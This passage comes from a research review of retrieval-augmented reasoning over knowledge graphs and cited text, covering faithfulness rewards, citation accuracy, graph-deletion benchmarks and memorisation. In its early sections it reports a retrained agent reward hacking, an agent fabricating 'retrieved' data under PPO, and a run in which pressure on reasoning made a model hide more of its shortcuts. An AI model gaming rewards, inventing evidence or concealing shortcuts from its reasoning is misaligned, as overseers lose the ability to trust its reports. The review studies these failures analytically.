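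With both rewards, the score for using the text rose by 8.5 percentage points (a relative gain of 14%) and the score for think-answer by 6.2 points (7.7%). But on 2WikiMultihopQA, the score for using the text barely moved, from 0.349 to 0.356.

The larger gain is less certain because the Qwen model that gave the reward also gave the final score. Some of the improvement could come from writing text that this model tends to score highly. Zhou and colleagues say they avoided this circularity by using a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that judge scored the existing agents, not the retrained ones. The version rewarded for its answers and for using the text provides better evidence. Its think-answer score rose from 0.808 to 0.869 even though the reward didn't include that score, so its output did become more consistent.

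The timing of the rewards also mattered. In the runs above, training rewarded only answers during the first pass through the data. When training rewarded use of the text from the start, that score was higher (0.766 instead of 0.697), but accuracy was lower (0.433 instead of 0.447). Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to score well without doing the task better. They may be right, but this version was no less accurate than Search-R1, and if the score really measured faithful reasoning, it would be the most faithful version they trained. Their reluctance to treat it as a success suggests that they don't fully trust the score either.

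### Consistent text without reliance

All three measures compare pieces of text, so they can't establish process faithfulness. An agent that has memorised that Tina Turner composed Nutbush City Limits can search anyway, cite a supporting passage and get full marks for a post-rationalised answer.

The information-think reward could even make such chains more common. If the passages do not mention the composer and the agent writes that it remembers Tina Turner, the judge should mark the thought down for an unsupported claim, even though the thought may accurately describe where the answer came from. Training then favours chains that leave out the memory, whether or not the agent stops using it.

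KG-R1's developers saw a cruder failure of this kind. When they replaced their training algorithm with PPO, which had worked best for Search-R1, the agent began to invent "retrieved" data in the expected format to earn rewards, and accuracy on CWQ fell from 65.3% to 35.7%. A program can catch invented data by comparing the agent's text with what the database returned, but it can't catch cases where the agent cites a true passage it did not need.

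Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

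The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, and it overstates how much open admissions declined. If the 26% is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

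Google's run and VERITAS both put training pressure on the model's text, and Google's result shows that the text can improve by the trainer's measure while the model's behaviour gets worse. The comparison is loose, because the pressure in Google's run reduced admissions of cheating, while Zhou and colleagues gave a small reward for using evidence, and remembering a composer is not cheating.

Altering the retrieved passages would show whether VERITAS changed more than the wording of the agent's thoughts. If only the wording improved, the retrained agent would follow the altered passages about as often as Search-R1 does. If it followed them more often, the reward would have increased its reliance on the evidence. Zhou and colleagues do not report such a test.

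### Citations in research reports

Commercial deep research agents run a similar loop for longer. They search, read, look for gaps in what they have found, and then write a multi-page report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks, which checked whether each cited web page supported its claim. The pages supported the claims 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 50 citations would contain between 3 and 11 that do not support their claims. The systems tested are now more than a year old.

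A cited page may also not exist, which is the problem *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* studies. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) cites recent evidence that working links can lead to pages that don't support the claim, so it checks every claim again against its source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tries to trace such mistakes to the part of the system that made them. This matters when several agents share the work, because an error in one agent's notes can end up in another's report.

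Even a rate of 94% measures only how often the data support the agent's claims. An agent could write a paragraph from memory and then find pages that agree with it, and every citation would pass. Researchers could detect this by altering a source and running the agent again, but they cannot edit the live web. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* uses a fixed collection of documents and a fixed search tool to make its scores reproducible. The same setup would let researchers change one document and see whether the report changes with it.

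## What happens when the data are incomplete, wrong or already memorised

Retrieval from structured data can repair a chain of thought only if the source contains the necessary facts, the facts are right, and the model did not already know them. The standard question sets WebQSP and CWQ guarantee the first condition because they include only questions for which a Freebase query returned an answer. Real graphs have gaps, so several groups have deleted triples to test how well graph methods work with missing facts.

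### Deleting the facts that an answer needs

In *Generate-on-Graph*, Xu, He and colleagues (2024) took questions from both sets, listed the triples on the path to each answer, and deleted each triple with a fixed probability. When they deleted a triple, they also deleted any other relation between its two entities. One question is about the time zone of the area where Apple has its headquarters. The damaged graph still links Apple to Cupertino but no longer contains (Cupertino, time zone, Pacific Standard Time).

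The Generate-on-Graph method searches the graph in steps, and the model can fill in a missing triple. It writes several versions of the triple, with related triples such as (Cupertino, located in, California) in the prompt, then picks the one it rates most likely to be right. The table gives Hits@1 with GPT-3.5.

| Method and question set | Full graph | 20% of needed triples deleted | 40% | 60% | 80% |
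|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph, CWQ | 47.2 | 40.5 | 37.9 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph, CWQ | 55.7 | 44.9 | 44.3 | 36.2 | 34.4 |
| StructGPT, WebQSP | 76.0 | 67.8 | 60.1 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Think-on-Graph, WebQSP | 76.9 | 70.3 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| Generate-on-Graph, WebQSP | 78.7 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 62.6 | 56.5 |

An ordinary chain of thought with no graph scored 38.8 on CWQ and 62.2 on WebQSP. Every method that searched a graph with 80% of the needed triples missing scored lower.

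Filling the gaps contributed little to the method's score. With Qwen 1.5 on CWQ at 40% deletion, removing the generating step lowered the score only from 50.6 to 48.6. With Llama 3, the damaged graph also made little difference, since the method scored 54.6 with it and 54.0 with no graph.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, found milder effects, probably because they deleted fewer of the relevant triples. On WebQSP, the accuracy of Reasoning on Graphs fell from 76.8% to 72.2% when they removed a random fifth of the triples. It fell to 65.4% when they removed one triple from one of the shortest paths to the answer, and to 50.5% with no graph. Think-on-Graph and a third method, G-Retriever, also did better with an incomplete graph than with none.

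One of Zhou and colleagues' questions is which country Justin Bieber was born in. The official path is a single triple that gives his nationality as Canadian. Without that triple, Reasoning on Graphs answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario", although the graph still recorded that he was born in London, Ontario, and that London is in Canada. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a failure to use an alternative path, but that path is the one that answers the question, since the official path gives only his nationality.

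### Leaving another path to the answer

A lower score after a deletion is hard to interpret if the question has become unanswerable. The same group therefore built a benchmark called BRINK, in which the remaining triples should still imply the deleted one (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, 2025). They made it as follows:

1. A program searches the graph for rules, for example that two children of the same parent are siblings.
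2. It deletes a triple that a rule can recover and keeps the triples that the rule needs.
3. GPT-4 writes a question about the deleted triple.
4. Random numbers replace the names of entities, so that a model cannot answer from memory.

The researchers tested six methods, including StructGPT, Think-on-Graph and Reasoning on Graphs. Most scored noticeably lower on the incomplete graphs, and the answers they lost were disproportionately those whose direct triple was missing. Generate-on-Graph, which they tested separately, also did badly. Multiplying two of its reported scores gives the share of questions for which it named the deleted answer. This share fell from about 58% to 16% on a graph of family relationships, and from 26% to 5% on a graph drawn from Freebase. Generate-on-Graph fills gaps from the model's memory, which is little help on the family graph because the people in it are identified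 by numbers.

However, some of the rules are only guesses. The program keeps a rule if its conclusion holds in at least 30% of the recorded cases that meet its conditions. In one example, person 139 is the father of person 14, and person 205 is an uncle of person 14. The expected conclusion is that 205 is 139's brother, but he could just as well be the brother of 14's mother. A model that sensibly declined to guess would lose marks. To check that the questions were answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant path and the rule, and it produced the expected answer at least 90% of the time. This tests whether a model can apply a rule it has been given, but not whether the rule is reliable.

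The position of the missing triple also matters. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed up to 30% of the triples supplied with each of 1,050 questions and tested 13 systems. Removing triples near the answer lowered every system's score by 10.3 to 21.3 F1 points. Removing triples near the entity in the question usually lowered scores only slightly, and one older trained system gained 24.1 points, presumably because it had fewer irrelevant triples to sort through.

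With all the triples present, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.3 when it received them as a list, 79.5 when it used Think-on-Graph to explore them, and 52.9 when it used StructGPT. StructGPT's original graph experiments lacked this control, in which the model is given the triples directly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to search methods, because these graphs were small enough to fit in a prompt and all of Freebase is not. But it suggests that the model can reason over the triples well enough and that the search procedure loses some of them.

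### Filling the gap or refusing

In the Cupertino example, a model that adds the time zone from memory answers correctly, but its chain then includes a triple that no source supports and that looks like the others. A system that leaves the triple out uses only supported triples but cannot answer the question.

Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) compared the two policies in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*. Their cautious method, TGComplete, searches Wikipedia for the missing fact, adds a triple only if the retrieved text supports it well enough, and otherwise leaves the gap. They ran both methods with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 questions from each set, after deleting 40% of the needed triples.

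| | CWQ: Generate-on-Graph | CWQ: TGComplete | WebQSP: Generate-on-Graph | WebQSP: TGComplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 39.3 | 38.3 | 64.0 | 68.3 |
| Triples added | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Added triples that matched a deleted one (%) | 2.6 | 15.2 | 13.5 | 21.4 |
| Added triples that a passage clearly supported (%) | 2.3 | 16.8 | 3.5 | 11.7 |

Caution did not detectably reduce accuracy, but this does not resolve the dilemma, because TGComplete is cautious only about adding triples. When the search fails, the model can still answer from memory. On CWQ, 29.6% of TGComplete's correct answers could not be reached through the graph, even with the added triples. If the system had refused to give those answers too, its accuracy would have fallen from 38.3% to 27.0%. That drop is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by requiring the data to support every answer.

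Even this estimate may be too low. For the other correct answers, Kang and colleagues checked only whether a path to the answer existed, and the model may have remembered some of those answers too. A stronger model would probably fill more gaps correctly, so it would lose more correct answers by refusing.

Requiring support from text also discards many true facts. On WebQSP, 50.2% of the triples that TGComplete rejected were correct. Across the deletion experiments, between 76% and 96% of the correct triples that the two methods proposed had no supporting passage in a collection of 6,040 Wikipedia articles. This search required a single article to mention both entities and state the relation, and it did not cover tables or the wider web. A broader search would find support for more of these triples.

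A system can also infer the missing fact from the triples that remain. *GR-Agent* gives a model tools for finding other paths, and it outperforms methods that need no training. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) also recovers missing paths from evidence in the graph, and its advantage over other untrained methods grows as the graph gets sparser. An inferred answer is better supported by the data than one recalled from the model's memory, but it is only as reliable as the inference. For example, following the graph from Justin Bieber to his father and then to his father's other children finds his brother, but also his sisters.

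### Official answers that are wrong or out of date

If the official answer is wrong, a system can lose marks for retrieving the right one. Zhang and colleagues audited 16 question sets by hand, checking whether the answer was true and the question clear in more than 1,000 randomly chosen examples. On average, 57% passed; for WebQSP and CWQ, about half did.

The rates for individual sets are rough, because most samples contained only 60 questions. Of the sampled questions, 30% passed for GrailQA and 20% for MetaQA, although the paper's text gives 25% for MetaQA. Some questions failed because they were ambiguous. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a comic-strip character or several athletes. Others, such as what to do in Atlanta today with children, have no factual answer.

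These error rates cast doubt on very high scores. Graph-constrained Reasoning scored 92.6% on WebQSP, so if only 52% of the official answers are sound, it must have matched an unsound one on at least 40% of the questions. The audit sample was small, but even if 62% of the answers were sound, the figure would be at least 30%. Some of these matches are harmless, because the official list was merely incomplete or the question was badly worded. In other cases, the system presumably repeated an error from Freebase or from its training questions.

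Freebase has had no maintenance since 2016, which is a particular problem for questions whose answers change, such as the one about Peru's president. The old graph's answer still counts as correct, so a system that consults a current source is marked wrong. Such questions can also show where an answer came from, because a recent model that gives the outdated name probably took it from the graph.

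Missing dates cause a similar error. One BRINK question asks who Ian Holm's spouse is, and the expected answer is Penelope Wilton, but the couple divorced in the early 2000s. The triple was true for about a decade, but it doesn't include the dates. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) damages graphs to test retrieval, partly by removing qualifying details like these.

Zhang and colleagues made a replacement, KGQAGen-10k. GPT-4.1 explores a small part of Wikidata and writes a question, an answer and a query. A program keeps the question only if the query returns the same answer after at most three corrections. Anyone can update the answers later by running the queries again, provided that someone has corrected Wikidata in the meantime. The team checked 300 of the questions by hand and judged 96.3% correct.

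### Questions that models can answer from memory

FreeBaseQA was the cleanest dataset in the audit, with nearly all of its sampled answers correct. It has a different weakness, which is that GPT-4o answered 90.4% of its questions without a graph.

A simple model explains why such a set says little about retrieval. Suppose a system already knows the answers to a share *m* of the questions, and retrieval supplies the answer to a share *r* of the rest. Its score is

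*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*.

If *m* is 0.9, a retriever that never works gives a score of 0.90 and one that works half the time gives 0.95. If *m* is 0.1, the same two retrievers give 0.10 and 0.55. The scores in the first case barely separate a useless retriever from a fairly good one. The formula also assumes that retrieval never turns a remembered correct answer into a wrong one, which the experiments with deleted triples contradict.

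A model may have memorised the fact or the test item. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searches very large text collections for benchmark questions, found that a large majority of the leaked entries appeared with both the question and the answer. Writing new questions avoids this leakage, but a model may still answer them from remembered facts. KGQAGen-10k starts from Wikipedia's list of vital articles, so many of its topics are well known, and GPT-4o alone answered 54.2% of its questions. Plan-on-Graph raised this to 60.2%, while giving GPT-4o the right triples raised it to 84.9%. Plan-on-Graph's search therefore achieved only about a fifth of the gain from supplying the right triples.

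Language models can memorise tables too. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) cites a study in which models had memorised much of Iris and Wine, two small tables popular in machine-learning courses.

The most direct way to rule out memory is to ask about facts newer than the model's training data. Kang and colleagues also used 200 questions that need up-to-date knowledge, such as facts from 2025. Generate-on-Graph answered 13.5% of them correctly and TGComplete 14.5%, far below their scores on the older sets. Such questions go out of date, because the next model may have learned the answers.

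Tests that use invented or anonymous entities do not go out of date as models train on newer data. In BRINK, replacing the numbers that stood for entities with real names raised the methods' scores considerably, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to memory. Some of the increase may instead come from the information in a name about whether an entity is a person, a city or a company. Realistic invented names, like those Detkov and colleagues used, keep that information while preventing recall.

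Private databases are another option, because a model cannot have learned records that were never public. But it can still rely on memorised habits. *Cleaning or Recalling?* cites work on company data in which models favoured familiar SQL even though the prompt documented a different query language.

How much memory contributes to correct answers varies greatly between public sources. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on questions for which the retrieved evidence was incomplete. Without added graph information, models correctly answered 34.6% of such questions on one part of HotpotQA and 58.4% on a set about scientific papers, but none of the multi-hop questions about documents from PubLayNet. Partial evidence may have helped with some correct answers, so these figures don't measure memory alone.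 Still, a correct answer to one of the PubLayNet questions is much better evidence that retrieval worked than a correct answer on the other two sets.

### What structured data still add

Defenders of retrieval can reply that memorisation is a flaw in the benchmarks, not in graphs and databases. People can update a database without retraining a model, auditors can look up each record, and databases cover facts too rare for a model to learn reliably.

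The argument about updating is sound if someone maintains the data, but nobody maintains Freebase. The evidence on auditing is less encouraging. Kang and colleagues had two reviewers examine 120 answers without knowing which method had produced them. The reviewers could verify 6.7% of TGComplete's answers and 5.0% of Generate-on-Graph's. TGComplete attached better sources to individual triples, but its answers were not noticeably easier to check.

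The same study provides some evidence that a graph is useful for rare facts. Among correct triples about little-known entities, 81% to 93% had no supporting passage in the Wikipedia collection, so searching ordinary text would often be a poor substitute for a graph. But some of these triples came from Generate-on-Graph, which produced them from the model's memory, so the model had already memorised some of the rare facts. Kang and colleagues do not report whether a graph helps more with rare entities than with famous ones, which would be a direct test.

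### What a sound test would contain

A test of a retrieval loop should ask the same question with several versions of the data. For a question about Justin Bieber's brother, the possible answers are these:

| What the graph contains | Answer based on the graph | Answer based on memory |
|---|---|---|
| All the triples | Jaxon Bieber | Jaxon Bieber |
| No "brother" triple, but enough family facts to infer it | Jaxon Bieber | Jaxon Bieber |
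| Nothing that leads to Jaxon | The data do not say | Jaxon Bieber |
| An invented name wherever Jaxon's appeared | The invented name | Jaxon Bieber |

Only the last two versions can show whether an answer came from the graph or from memory. Experiments that delete triples and then count "Jaxon Bieber" as correct reward a system for ignoring the missing data. If the aim is to test whether the data support an answer, the system should respond to the third version by saying that the data do not contain the answer, or by labelling its answer as coming from memory.

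The researchers would also need to run the same model once with no graph and once with exactly the right triples in its prompt. The first run measures how well the model answers from memorised facts alone, and the second measures how well it could do with perfect retrieval. People should check the official answers and record the date on which each was true. Scoring should penalise extra wrong names in an answer, as F1 does.

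To test the written reasoning as well, the researchers would change a fact in the middle of the path, such as the name of Bieber's father, and give the new father different children. A chain that reflects the process should name the new father, and the answer should be one of his sons. If the chain names the new father but the answer is still Jaxon, the model has read the data without using them to answer. BRINK comes closest to the second version in the table, but Zhou and colleagues scored only the answers, so their results do not show whether the chain named the correct path when the answer was correct.
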